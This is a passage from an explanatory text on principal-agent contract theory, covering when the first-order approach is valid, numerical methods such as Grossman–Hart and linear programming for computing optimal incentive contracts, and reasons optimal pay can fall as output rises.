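For other utility functions, the theorem requires Jewitt's utility condition and a further condition on how risk aversion behaves at high wealth. Constant absolute risk aversion satisfies both, and so does constant relative risk aversion above 1. Deductions in the safe region must also be able to create enough incentive. The incentive from deducting one unit of utility after every outcome in the region, multiplied by the largest possible deduction, must exceed the marginal cost of the intended effort. The Poisson, exponential, gamma, geometric and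 binomial distributions can all qualify alongside the normal, provided that the agent's initial wealth is low enough. An extension covers the same distributions when relative risk aversion is below 1.

The proof tracks how the strike price changes as the reservation utility rises. A higher reservation utility raises λ and increases the utility an agent loses by getting zero pay instead of the pay for an average result. If zero pay still covered a wide range of bad results, this loss alone would create more incentive than the local condition allows. The strike price therefore has to fall until zero pay occurs only inside the safe region. Low pay in that region helps make the agent's expected utility concave, because the probabilities there are convex in effort. Convexity from the remaining outcomes shrinks as λ grows, and eventually the curvature of the effort cost outweighs it.

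Azevedo and Wolff plot optimal contracts for the manager with normally distributed output and logarithmic utility, at reservation wages from −$1,000 to $50,000. The first-order approach fails at −$1,000 and is valid at every positive wage they show.

The first-order solution fails at a negative reservation wage because the manager would do better by making no effort. Making no effort costs him nothing and the owner can never pay him less than zero, so he can always secure at least the value of his savings. Any candidate contract that leaves him with less than this at the intended effort must fail. As the reservation wage rises, the owner has to offer more, which raises the manager's utility at the intended effort faster than his utility from making no effort.

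The theorem gives no threshold for "high enough," and its proof requires much stronger conditions than the example needs. If the manager's lowest possible effort is zero, the safe region contains only output below −$50,000. The proof does not cover the contract computed earlier for this manager, which has a strike price of about $28,000, but that contract still passes the check. Azevedo and Wolff compare their result to the central limit theorem, which is useful only because samples of reasonable size are large enough in practice.

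They tested whether the first-order approach is valid in 25 numerical specifications, using eight families of distributions and coefficients of relative risk aversion from 0.25 to 2. They also varied the noise, the agent's savings and the cost of effort, and chose the numbers to represent a task worth around $100,000. None of the specifications satisfies the earlier sufficient conditions, and some do not meet the numerical requirements of the new theorem. Leaving aside Student's t, the approach was valid in every specification above a threshold wage. This threshold was at most slightly above the monopsony wage, the wage the agent would get if the owner could ignore the participation constraint.

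Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, give exponentially distributed output with constant relative risk aversion as a case where the first-order approach is invalid. The approach can fail in this case, but Azevedo and Wolff's results show that it is valid when the agent's reservation utility is high. Its validity therefore depends on the agent's reservation utility as well as on the output distribution and the utility function.

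### Where the theorem stops

Student's t distribution is the exception in the experiments, as the first-order approach often fails with it even when the reservation utility is high. Azevedo and Wolff deliberately included it as a hard case because its safe region is empty in all their examples. In the specification they plot, output has a scale parameter of $20,000 and 1.15 degrees of freedom, which makes extreme outputs common.

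Suppose the intended effort is $100,000. The score is lowest, at about −0.050, when output is near $79,000. At zero output it is only about −0.021, because a result that bad is more likely to be a freak event than a sign of slightly low effort. The formula therefore penalises a total collapse less than a modest shortfall, so an agent who makes no effort avoids most of the penalty.

The theorem also requires a risk-averse agent. Azevedo and Wolff give counterexamples in which the agent is risk-neutral and the first-order approach fails even though the distribution meets their conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the risk-neutral version of the problem that computer scientists prefer. Even with risk-averse agents, the approach fails mostly when the participation constraint has little or no effect, so an owner whose manager has no good alternative should be the most cautious about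 relying on it.

Finally, the theorem takes the intended effort as given. In practice the owner chooses it, and a manager with excellent alternatives is so expensive to motivate that the owner may ask for hardly any effort. The first-order approach could then give the right answer for a trivial reason. Azevedo and Wolff let the owner choose the effort in their experiments and find that the approach does about as well, but they have not proved a theorem for that case.

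Jung, Kim and Lee (2023) try to do without concavity. They argue that it is a stronger requirement than the approach needs, since the agent's utility only has to be highest at the intended effort. Their conditions instead compare the candidate contract with a simpler "proxy" contract.

### Plotting the agent's utility

A principal can check a particular contract without these theorems. She can compute the candidate, calculate the agent's expected utility at every possible effort, and see whether any effort would give him more than the intended one. Azevedo and Wolff's online interactive examples plot expected utility against effort beneath the contract and update both plots as the reservation utility changes.

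The table below does this for two candidate contracts in the manager example, both with an intended effort of $100,000. The milder contract is the one with the strike price of about $28,000. The harsher one comes from the formula when the participation constraint does not bind (λ = 0). It pays nothing until output reaches about $124,000 and then about $2.05 for each further dollar. Each entry is the sure wage for no effort, to the nearest $1,000, that would leave the manager equally well off.

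| Effort | Milder contract | Harsher contract |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $13,000 | −$2,000 |
| $100,000 (intended) | $19,000 | −$5,000 |
| $150,000 | $11,000 | −$2,000 |

Both contracts satisfy the local condition at $100,000, but the manager's payoff there is at a maximum under the milder contract and at a local minimum under the harsher one. Under the harsher contract, he would be better off with almost any other effort in the table's range, and he does best by making no effort and living on his savings.

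The plot should cover the whole range of actions, including the extremes, because a search that starts near the intended effort may never reach the other local maximum. The lowest effort is especially important to check, since it was the tempting alternative in Kirkegaard's employment example and is again under the harsher contract. Kirkegaard proves that, for monotone contracts in a class of problems where returns to effort first increase and then diminish, it is the only distant action worth checking.

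If the principal is choosing which effort to induce, she can compute a candidate contract for each level and check only the most profitable one. The first-order approach never understates the profit she can earn at an intermediate effort, so if that candidate passes the check, no other contract for an intermediate effort can beat it. She still has to compare it with the best contracts for the lowest and highest efforts, where the local condition need not hold exactly. If the most profitable candidate fails the check, she has to add a constraint that makes the intended effort at least as good for the agent as the action the agent preferred, then solve the problem again.

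## Computing the exact optimum when the first-order approach fails

If the agent has only a few possible actions, the principal can write out every incentive constraint and solve the problem numerically, without the first-order approach. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) showed how to do this for a risk-averse agent, using what is usually called the Grossman–Hart method. As before, the principal finds the cheapest contract for each action and then picks the most profitable action, but the first step now uses the full incentive constraint instead of the local condition.

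### Choosing utilities instead of payments

These inequalities are hard to work with when the unknowns are sums of money. For the salesperson with square-root utility on the first product line, high effort is worthwhile only if the square root of his pay in a good month, in thousands of dollars, exceeds that of his pay in a poor month by at least 2. A contract that pays $0 for a poor month and $4,000 for a good one meets this condition, and so does one that pays $4,000 and $16,000. The average of the two pays $2,000 and $10,000 and fails, because the square roots differ by only 1.75. The set of acceptable contracts is therefore not convex, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable contracts can be unacceptable. As a result, a solver that improves a contract in small steps can stop at one that is only locally the best.

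The problem disappears if the principal chooses the utility she gives the agent in each outcome. In utility units the two contracts are (0, 2) and (2, 4), and their average, (1, 3), still has a gap of 2. Write vⱼ for the agent's utility from pay in outcome j, fⱼ(a) for the probability of that outcome under action a, and h(v) for the money it takes to provide utility v, which is the inverse of u. To implement action a, the principal chooses the numbers vⱼ so as to

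- minimise Σⱼ fⱼ(a)·h(vⱼ),
- subject to Σⱼ fⱼ(a)·vⱼ − c(a) ≥ Σⱼ fⱼ(a′)·vⱼ − c(a′) for every other action a′,
- and Σⱼ fⱼ(a)·vⱼ − c(a) ≥ Ū.

Every constraint is now linear in the unknowns. The cost is convex because a risk-averse agent needs a larger increase in pay for each further unit of utility. With square-root utility, for instance, h(v) is v². Any local minimum is therefore global, and standard software can verify that a solution is optimal. A floor on payments only adds a lower limit on each vⱼ.

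The change of variable requires that the agent's preferences over income gambles not depend on his action. This condition holds if the cost of effort is subtracted from his utility. It also holds if he has constant absolute risk aversion and pays for effort in money, because effort then multiplies his utility from pay by a constant and the constraints remain linear. It fails if he has logarithmic utility and pays for effort in money, because working harder leaves him poorer and more averse to risk.

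There may also be no cheapest contract. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, sketches Mirrlees's example of a risk-averse agent whose output is normally distributed and whom the principal can punish without limit. She pays a flat wage unless output falls below some extremely low level, in which case she imposes a terrible punishment. The lower she sets that level, the closer she gets to the first-best, but she never reaches it, so for any such contract there is a better one. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, note that Grossman and Hart rule out such cases mainly by assuming that the probabilities the agent controls stay above some positive number.

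With n actions, the principal solves n of these programs and compares the profits. This gives a numerical pay schedule rather than a formula, and in general such schedules follow few rules. Lecture slides from Columbia University list the two that Grossman and Hart proved for any finite problem: as the outcome improves, neither the agent's pay nor the amount the principal keeps can fall at every step.

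### The linear program for a risk-neutral agent

A risk-neutral agent's utility from pay is the pay itself, so the cost becomes linear too. With a floor of zero on payments, the cheapest contract for action a solves a linear program:

- minimise Σⱼ fⱼ(a)·wⱼ,
- subject to Σⱼ [fⱼ(a) − fⱼ(a′)]·wⱼ ≥ c(a) − c(a′) for every other action a′,
- and wⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The participation constraint is redundant if the reservation utility is zero and one of the agent's actions has zero cost. The floor on pay ensures that he gets at least zero from that action, and the incentive constraint gives him at least as much from the intended action. The floor also keeps average pay from falling below zero, so a cheapest contract exists whenever any contract satisfies the constraints.

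Sometimes no contract can induce a given action. Dütting and colleagues show that this happens exactly when some random mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. Suppose the salesperson has a third option, medium effort, that gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 for the three kinds of month. Choosing between low and high effort by tossing a coin gives the same probabilities at an average cost of $1,000. If medium effort costs more than that, no contract can induce it, because under any contract its average pay is halfway between the average pay for the other two.

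Every linear program has a dual, a second program that puts a price on each constraint of the first. Here the dual has one price, μ(a′), for each action the contract must deter:

- maximise Σ μ(a′)·[c(a) − c(a′)], summing over the other actions,
- subject to Σ μ(a′)·[fⱼ(a) − fⱼ(a′)] ≤ fⱼ(a) for every outcome j,
- and μ(a′) ≥ 0 for every other action a′.

The price μ(a′) is the amount by which average pay rises when the contract must make a better than a′ by one more unit. Promising one more dollar for outcome j costs fⱼ(a) on average, and the left-hand side of the inequality for j is what that dollar contributes to incentives, valued at these prices. At the optimum, the contribution never exceeds the cost, and the principal pays only for outcomes where the two are equal. Any prices that satisfy the dual's constraints give a lower bound on average pay, and the highest such bound equals the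 minimum, so the prices can be used to prove that a contract is optimal.

With n actions, some cheapest contract pays for at most n − 1 outcomes. Suppose a cheapest contract pays for n or more. There are only n − 1 incentive constraints, so the principal can change several payments together without affecting any of the constraints. Average pay must also stay the same, since otherwise this change or its reverse would make the contract cheaper. She can continue the change until one payment reaches zero, and repeat this until at most n − 1 payments are positive.

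If the salesperson is risk-neutral and has only two actions, a single payment is enough. On the first product line the company pays $6,667 for a good month and nothing otherwise. This makes high effort exactly $2,000 more attractive than low effort, at an average cost of $3,333.

### A six-outcome example

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen illustrate the method with four actions and six outcomes. The agent is risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative.

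| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0125 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 4.9875 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 5.0875 |

Three of the four programs are easy to solve. Action 1 costs the agent nothing, so the principal pays nothing. For action 2, she can pay 4 for an outcome of 5, which costs her 1 on average and leaves the agent no better off with any other action. For action 4, she can pay 8.8 for an outcome of 5.2, which only action 4 can produce, at an average cost of 2.2. In both cases average pay equals the agent's cost of the action, so no contract could implement it for less.

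Action 3 takes more work. It never leads to outcomes of 1, 1.1 or 5.2, so paying for them would only make the other actions more attractive, and the cheapest contract pays nothing for them. Let p, q and r be the payments for 4.9, 5 and 5.1. Average pay is 0.375p + 0.375q + 0.25r, and the incentive constraints are

- 0.125p + 0.375q + 0.25r ≥ 2, to deter action 1,
- 0.125q + 0.25r ≥ 1, to deter action 2,
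- 0.375p − 0.125r ≥ −0.2, to deter action 4.

If action 4 did not exist, the principal could pay 8 for an outcome of 5.1 and nothing for any other outcome, at an average cost of exactly 2. But under this contract the agent would earn 3 on average from action 4, or 0.8 after costs, so he would choose that action. The principal has to spread the payments across outcomes to avoid this.

Suppose all three constraints bind. The third gives r = 3p + 1.6, and putting this into the second gives q = 4.8 − 6p. The first then becomes 17.6 − 11p = 16, so p = 8/55, q = 216/55 and r = 112/55. In decimals, the contract pays (0, 0, 0.145, 3.927, 2.036, 0) for the six outcomes. Average pay under the four actions is 0.036, 1.036, 2.036 and 2.236. After costs the agent gets 0.036 from every action, so he is indifferent and, by the usual convention, takes the one the principal prefers.

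The dual prices prove that no cheaper contract implements action 3. They are 9/11 for action 1, 6/11 for action 2 and 8/11 for action 4. Multiplying each incentive constraint by its price and adding the three gives 0.375p + 0.375q + 0.25r ≥ 2.036. The left-hand side is average pay, so every contract that satisfies the constraints costs at least 2.036. Because all three prices are positive, a contract costs exactly 2.036 only if all three constraints bind, and only one contract makes all three bind.

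| Intended action | Payments | Average pay | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | None | 0 | 2.013 |
| Action 2 | 4 for an outcome of 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Action 3 | 0.145 for 4.9, 3.927 for 5, 2.036 for 5.1 | 2.036 | 2.951 |
| Action 4 | 8.8 for an outcome of 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.888 |

The principal therefore asks for action 3. The optimal contract pays 3.927 for an outcome of 5, about half as much for 5.1, and nothing for 5.2, the best outcome. It has three positive payments, the most an optimal contract can need when there are four actions. Dütting and colleagues add that the principal cannot implement action 3 this cheaply with fewer than three positive payments, or with payments that never fall as the outcome improves.

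### No-jump constraints

When effort is continuous, Mirrlees proposed keeping the local condition and adding back only the constraints that affect the solution. Each of these, called a no-jump constraint, requires that the agent not prefer a particular distant action â to the intended one.

Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, illustrate the idea with a contract that is a single number, z. The agent chooses an action a between −2 and 2 and gets −za − (a² − 1)², while the principal gets za − 2a². The agent's reservation utility is −2. The first-order approach gives z = 3/2 and a = 1/2, or the same values with both signs reversed, with a payoff of 0.25 for the principal. But at z = 3/2, a = 1/2 is a local minimum of the agent's utility. He chooses a ≈ −1.15 instead, and the principal gets −4.38.

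Adding the no-jump constraints for â = 1 and â = −1 rules out every action strictly between −1 and 1. The principal's best remaining choice, and the true optimum, is z = 0 with an action of 1 or −1, which gives her −2.

Ke and Ryan could pick those two constraints because they had already solved the problem by inspection. In general, Mirrlees's method needs a no-jump constraint for every action at which the agent's utility is flat, and the set of such actions changes with the contract. Nobody has a general procedure for listing them. The method is therefore most useful when the alternative that would tempt the agent is known in advance from theory. For example, Kirkegaard proved that in one class of problems, the lowest effort is the only distant action worth checking.

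### Searching for the hardest action to deter

Ke and Ryan's method finds the no-jump constraint by optimisation. In the original problem, the principal chooses an intended action and a contract, and the contract must deter the agent's best alternative. Ke and Ryan instead first fix a single alternative â for each intended action a, and then find the best contract that deters it. They choose the â that leaves the principal with the lowest payoff, and finally the a that makes this lowest payoff as high as possible. They call this the sandwich method because the minimisation over alternatives comes between the maximisations over actions and contracts.

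The new order makes the innermost problem easy because, with only one alternative to deter, the best contract follows the two-action formula, with â replacing low effort. For any pair of actions this contract is unique, and it changes smoothly with the pair as long as the two actions differ. Finding the worst alternative then requires searching over only one number. This search sometimes has no solution because the payoff keeps falling as â approaches a. In that case, the local condition at a replaces the no-jump constraint. When the first-order approach is valid, both methods give the same contract.

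Changing the order could overstate the principal's payoff, since a contract that deters one alternative might not deter another. Ke and Ryan prove that the answer is exact if the output distribution satisfies the MLRC and the participation constraint is set at the utility the agent actually gets at the optimum. Their intuition is that the new order lets the principal respond to the agent's alternative, which would normally be an advantage. But if the agent's utility is already as low as it can go, she cannot use that advantage to take more from him.

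The right number is the reservation utility if the optimal contract always pays at least some fixed margin above the minimum wage. When the minimum wage binds, the agent may get more than his reservation utility, and the principal has to search for the number. For each candidate, she solves the problem, works out what the agent would do under the resulting contract, and compares her actual payoff with the payoff predicted by the solution. She takes the smallest candidate that minimises the gap. In the example with z, the right number is 0, the agent's utility at the true optimum, and using the reservation utility of −2 gives the wrong answer.

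The method also assumes that the agent is risk-averse, that output is continuous with the same range under every action, and that an optimal contract exists. It may fail for Student's t distribution, which violates the MLRC. The method is most useful for theory, because it yields a formula for the contract and identifies the action that constrains it. Using it numerically requires several nested searches.

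### Polynomial methods

When the agent's expected utility is a polynomial in effort, algebra can replace the infinite list of incentive constraints, using an approach Philipp Renner and Karl Schmedders developed in 2015. The constraints require that the utility the agent loses by deviating to any effort a is never negative. This loss is also a polynomial in a, so the principal can guarantee that it is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, multiplied where necessary by factors that are never negative over the range of possible efforts.

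Kirkegaard's employment example shows how such a proof works. The project goes well with probability a + (a² − a³)/2, effort costs a, and the best contract asks for an effort of ½. It gives the agent a utility of 2 for failure and 2 + 8/9 for success. His loss from choosing a different effort a is then

a − (8/9)·[a + (a² − a³)/2] = a·(1 − 2a)²/9.

Effort is never negative and neither is a square, so no effort can beat ½.

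When effort varies along one dimension, every polynomial that is non-negative on an interval has a representation of this kind. Once the intended action is fixed, a solver can search for the utilities vⱼ and the squares together, and the problem remains convex. The approach needs neither the MLRC nor a concave utility of effort, and it covers every effort in the interval. It works well when each outcome's probability is a polynomial in effort, as with a binomial number of successes. Normally distributed output does not meet this condition, so the principal would first have to approximate the agent's utility by a polynomial, and a close approximation may need a high degree and a much larger program.

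### Adding constraints one at a time

Azevedo and Wolff automate the procedure of checking a candidate contract and adding a constraint if it fails. Their algorithm starts with only participation and the local condition, solves for the cheapest contract, and searches the agent's whole range of actions for the best deviation. If that deviation gains him more than a small tolerance, the algorithm adds a no-jump constraint for it and solves again. After it has added constraints for actions a₁, a₂ and so on, the pay formula above the floor is

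1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ·s(x) + Σᵢ μᵢ·[1 − f(x | aᵢ)/f(x | a₀)].

Each constraint adds one multiplier, μᵢ, and one term. The solver only has to find these few multipliers, however many outcomes are possible, and it can do so by maximising a concave function.

The extra terms explain why the optimal contract for the manager with logarithmic utility and normal output sometimes curves. Suppose the intended effort is $100,000 and the tempting alternative is no effort. With output x in thousands of dollars, the bracket is 1 − exp(2 − 0.04x). It is about −6.4 at zero output, zero at $50,000 and 0.86 at $100,000, and it never exceeds 1. The extra term therefore lowers pay sharply for very bad results, which are much more likely if the manager does nothing, but adds nearly the same amount for good and excellent results.

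Each cost minimisation took between 3 and 14 milliseconds in Azevedo and Wolff's benchmarks, partly because the first candidate often passes. The algorithm solved all their examples, including those with Student's t distribution. It needs formulas for the output distribution and the agent's utility, but not the MLRC. For continuous effort, it is usually the best method to try first.

The algorithm is not guaranteed to stop, because there are infinitely many actions it might have to add. As a fallback, Azevedo and Wolff divide output and effort into grids and solve the Grossman–Hart convex program, which took 230 to 240 milliseconds to solve. The solution is guaranteed to be optimal for the grid, but the agent might still gain slightly from an effort between two grid points.

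In one comparison of the two solvers, Azevedo and Wolff used 201 levels of output, 200 levels of effort and a standard deviation of $10,000. The solvers gave nearly the same average pay and nearly the same payments for ordinary outcomes. But the convex program's payments for very unlikely outcomes were erratic, because changing them barely affects the average pay that the program minimises. Jagged payments for rare outcomes may therefore come from the solver rather than the optimal contract. The principal can check by recomputing those payments from the pay formula.

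## Reading the shape: why pay can fall as output rises

Once the principal has ruled out numerical noise, any remaining fall in pay as output rises has an economic cause. Higher output may be weaker evidence of effort than lower output. The principal may need to keep the agent from choosing an action that takes more effort than the one she wants. Or the agent may control something besides effort, such as how much risk to take. Each explanation rests on a different assumption about the agent, so a principal who finds the cause knows which assumption to check.

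### When a better result is weaker evidence

On the second product line, pay falls because the likelihood ratio falls between a fair month and a good one. The probabilities in that example are simply given, but Holmström points out that the same thing can happen when output is effort plus noise, so that extra effort always raises output whatever the luck. A noise distribution with two humps is enough to cause it.

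Suppose effort is either 0 or 1, and the noise is equally likely to come from either of two normal distributions, centred at 0 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. Output is then usually near 0 or 6 under low effort, and near 1 or 7 under high effort. The table gives the likelihood ratio of high to low effort and the optimal pay for an agent with logarithmic utility and $20,000 of savings, when λ = 100 and μ = 10 in thousands of dollars.

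| Output | Likelihood ratio | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | $83,900 |
| 3 | 6.1 | $88,400 |
| 5 | 0.22 | $45,300 |
| 7 | 1.65 | $83,900 |
| 9 | 12.2 | $89,200 |

These multipliers correspond to one cost of effort and one reservation utility. Other values would change the amounts, but pay would still never fall as the ratio rises.

An output of 3 earns nearly twice as much as an output of 5, and more than an output of 7. The ratio peaks at about 7.8 near an output of 2.7, drops to about 0.13 near 4.3 and then climbs again. An output higher than 3 earns more than an output of 3 only if it exceeds about 8.3, which happens about 5 per cent of the time when the agent works hard.

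Holmström suggests thinking of the humps as bad times and good times. An output of 5 almost certainly means that times were good, when a hard worker would typically have produced 7 and a slacker 6, so it is high in absolute terms but disappointing for the conditions. An output of 3 is surprising under either effort level, but much less likely under low effort. With high effort, it takes a bad-times draw two standard deviations above the centre, while with low effort it takes a draw three standard deviations from the centre of either hump.

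The shape therefore depends on the principal not knowing whether times are good. If she knew, she would compare a 5 only with other results from good times, and the likelihood ratio would rise with output in each state, as would pay. She would still pay more for a 3 in bad times than for a 5 in good times, but few people would find that odd, because she would be judging each result against others from the same conditions.

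In this example, if the centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, the two humps merge into one and the MLRC holds, so the ratio never falls. The MLRC also holds if effort moves output by at least the distance between the centres. Pay falls when effort has a modest effect on output and the agent's circumstances have a large one. This plausibly describes many jobs, but Holmström calls the result empirically implausible, and economists usually exclude it by assuming the MLRC.

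### When the principal must deter too much effort

Pay can fall as output rises even when the MLRC holds for every pair of actions. In the six-outcome example, only the most costly of the four actions can produce the best outcome, yet the optimal contract pays nothing when that outcome occurs. The MLRC holds because each action's probabilities are those of the previous action shifted up by one outcome, so a better outcome is always at least as strong evidence of the costlier action.

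The principal wants the agent to take action 3, but the agent is tempted by action 4. Moving from action 3 to action 4 costs the agent only 0.2, whereas each earlier step costs 1. The step raises the average outcome by only 0.1, so it is a waste to the principal. But a contract that rewards the best outcomes generously would make it worthwhile for the agent.

The next table shows what one more unit of pay for each outcome costs the principal on average, and how much more attractive it makes action 3 relative to each alternative.

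| Outcome | Average cost | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Paying for an outcome of 5.1 is the cheapest way to deter the two easier actions, but it makes action 4 more tempting. The principal therefore moves part of the reward to 5, which is equally likely under actions 3 and 4, and pays a little for 4.9, which action 4 never produces. Paying for 5.2 can only hurt her, even though an agent who takes action 3 never produces it. She would have to pay more for other outcomes to keep him from switching to action 4, so each unit promised for 5.2 would raise his average pay by about 0.18.

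The CDFC fails here because a mix of two actions can make low outcomes less likely than a single action with the same average cost. An agent who takes action 2 with probability 1/6 and action 4 with probability 5/6 bears the same average cost as one who takes action 3, but his outcome is 5 or worse only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for action 3. Extra effort therefore does not have diminishing returns, and the agent may prefer to do more than the principal asks.

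The pay formula has the same feature when the agent is risk-averse. Each binding constraint adds a term μᵢ·[1 − f(x | aᵢ)/f(x | a₀)]. Under the MLRC, this term rises with output if aᵢ is less costly to the agent than the intended action a₀, and falls if aᵢ is more costly. If both kinds of constraint bind, pay depends on the sum of a rising term and a falling term, so it can rise or fall with output.

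Grossman and Hart made this point in 1983 with an example that Monahan and Vemuri (1987), in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts*, later re-examined. The agent's utility from pay is the cube root of three times the payment, and he chooses among three actions:

| | Low outcome | Middle outcome | High outcome | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
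| Action 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.77 |

The cheapest contract for action 2 pays 0, 0.94 and 0.77 for the low, middle and high outcomes. The multipliers are 1.25 for participation, 2 for deterring action 1 and 1 for deterring action 3. The right-hand side of the formula is 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 for the middle outcome and 1.25 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.75 for the high outcome. The high outcome is strong evidence against action 1, but it is twice as likely under action 3 as under action 2, so the principal pays less for it than for the middle outcome.

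Grossman and Hart concluded that an optimal contract can be non-monotone even when the MLRC holds. Their calculation is correct, but it covers only the first stage of the principal's problem, which is to find the cheapest contract for a given action. They said it was easy to find values for the three outcomes that would make the principal choose action 2, but Monahan and Vemuri proved that no such values exist.

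In this example, the principal will ask for either the least effort (action 1) or the most (action 3). Moving from action 1 to action 2 raises the chance of at least the middle outcome by 1/3 and the chance of the high one by 1/4. Moving from action 2 to action 3 raises them by 1/4 and 1/3. Whatever the outcomes are worth, the first move can therefore add at most 4/3 as much value as the second. The first move increases the wage bill by 0.538 and the second by 0.172. If the second isn't worth 0.172, the first is worth at most 0.229, far less than the wages it adds. A flat wage induces the least effort, and pay that rises with output induces the most, since there is no higher-effort action to deter.

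Monahan and Vemuri then proved that with three outcomes and any finite number of actions, the MLRC alone makes the principal's optimal contract monotone. They suspected that the result would extend to more outcomes. The six-outcome example gives good reason to doubt this, because the principal does prefer action 3 there. The example falls outside their model because its agent is risk-neutral, its payments have a floor and some of its probabilities are zero. The zeros matter little, though, since replacing them with tiny positive probabilities that preserve the MLRC would barely change the payments.

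A principal who finds that pay falls as output rises should therefore check that this happens in the contract for the action she wants, not just in the contract for another action she considered.

### When the agent chooses more than effort

So far the agent has chosen only how hard to work. Many agents also choose what to work on, and the principal often can't observe that choice either. In *Initiative*, Chade and Swinkels (2025) study an agent who can take a safe project or a risky one. Effort affects the result only on the risky project, which is more likely than the safe one to end very badly or very well. The principal wants the agent to choose the risky project and then work hard on it.

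One of their examples is a salesperson who can pursue dependable clients who place small orders or speculative ones who might place a large order. The numbers below are for a simple version with three outcomes. The salesperson again has square-root utility, loses 0.6 units of utility from working hard and can get a utility of 2 elsewhere. Pursuing dependable clients takes no effort.

| | No order ($0) | Small order ($10,000) | Large order ($50,000) |
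|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative clients, hard work | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Speculative clients, little effort | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Safe clients | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pay that deters only low effort | $2,560 | $6,760 | $12,960 |
| Pay that also deters safe clients | $3,610 | $1,960 | $15,210 |

If the company worries only about effort, it pays more for each better result. But under that contract the salesperson can pursue safe clients, usually bring in a small order, and get a utility of 2.6 without working hard. To prevent this, the company has to make small orders less rewarding, because they are the typical result of pursuing safe clients. The new contract pays less for a small order than for no order at all. It costs the company $360 more on average and leaves it $14,080, compared with $12,000 if it pays a flat wage and accepts safe clients.

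In the pay formula, the extra constraint adds a term that is positive for very bad and very good results and negative for middling ones. A bad result is evidence of low effort but also of initiative, so the principal punishes it less. A middling result is better news about effort but bad news about initiative, so she pays less for it. An excellent result is good news about both, so she pays more for it. Chade and Swinkels show that under some conditions the new contract crosses the old one exactly twice, with higher pay at both ends and lower pay in the middle. If the safe project is tempting enough, pay falls as results improve over part of the range.

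In the model, a firm that wants its employees to take risks must be lenient about failure and also avoid paying too much for mediocre results. People often mention only the leniency.

The principal does not always treat failure leniently. Encouraging initiative can weaken the incentive to work, and she may restore it by punishing the very worst results more harshly than before. If encouraging initiative instead strengthens that incentive, she may pay less for the very best results. In a much more general setting, Chade and Swinkels find that the two contracts cross at most three times and that a range of middling results still earns less.

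The need for initiative also changes how much effort the principal wants. At low effort, incentives are weak and middling results earn little anyway. At high effort, large rewards for excellent results encourage both effort and initiative. Moderate effort is affected most, because paying for middling results would otherwise be a good way to motivate it. The principal therefore tends to ask for less effort if output isn't very valuable and more if it is.

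An agent may also be tempted to take too much risk. Suppose a fund manager can secretly replace a portfolio with one that has the same average return but twice the standard deviation. If returns are normally distributed, the switch makes large gains and large losses more likely, so both are evidence of it. A principal who wants to deter the switch will pay less for an exceptional gain than for a moderately good year. She has more reason to worry under limited liability, because the manager shares in the gains but can lose no more than his pay.

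Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, note that the MLRC fails once the agent controls risk. They mention a 1985 model by Bhattacharya and Pfleiderer in which the manager's pay rises with the return up to its mean and falls beyond it. In that model managers have private forecasts, and the contract gets them to report these truthfully.

Palomino and Prat assume that a manager can secretly destroy part of the return, so the principal must use a contract in which pay never falls as the return rises. If the first-order approach is valid, one of the best such contracts pays a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the manager take more risk. When the effect of effort is small, the manager takes too much risk if departing from the efficient level of risk sharply lowers the average return, and too little if it lowers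 it only slightly. The manager takes too little risk in the second case because the principal sets a low threshold, which reduces risk-taking considerably and makes a lazy manager easier to detect.

### When pay rises again

Grossman and Hart show that neither the agent's pay nor the amount the principal keeps can fall at every step up in output. With two outcomes there is only one step, so pay can't fall, and the bonus for success can't exceed the extra value that success brings.

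With more outcomes, Rogerson's two conditions are enough, because under the CDFC a costlier action never creates the constraint that would push pay down.

Ke and Ryan's result does not require the CDFC. They assume that output can take any value in an interval, that every action can produce any of these outputs, and that the agent is risk-averse. They also assume that an optimal contract exists for the intended action and gives the agent exactly the reservation utility. According to their theorem, the MLRC then guarantees an optimal contract in which pay never falls as output rises. They argue that a continuous range of outputs gives the principal enough flexibility for a single no-jump constraint to determine the contract. The alternative in that constraint is an easier action, so the two-action formula applies and pay rises with the likelihood ratio.

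One of Ke and Ryan's examples adapts Holmström's repairman, with the same exponential output and the same utility from pay. Effort a now ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, its disutility is 1 − (a − ½)², and the minimum wage is 1/16. The first-order approach gives a flat wage of 0.25 as the contract for inducing an effort of 0.5, but the agent would respond with 0.1. Their contract instead rises with output from about 0.12 towards 0.32. It makes the agent indifferent between efforts of 0.5 and about 0.15, and no other effort is better for him.

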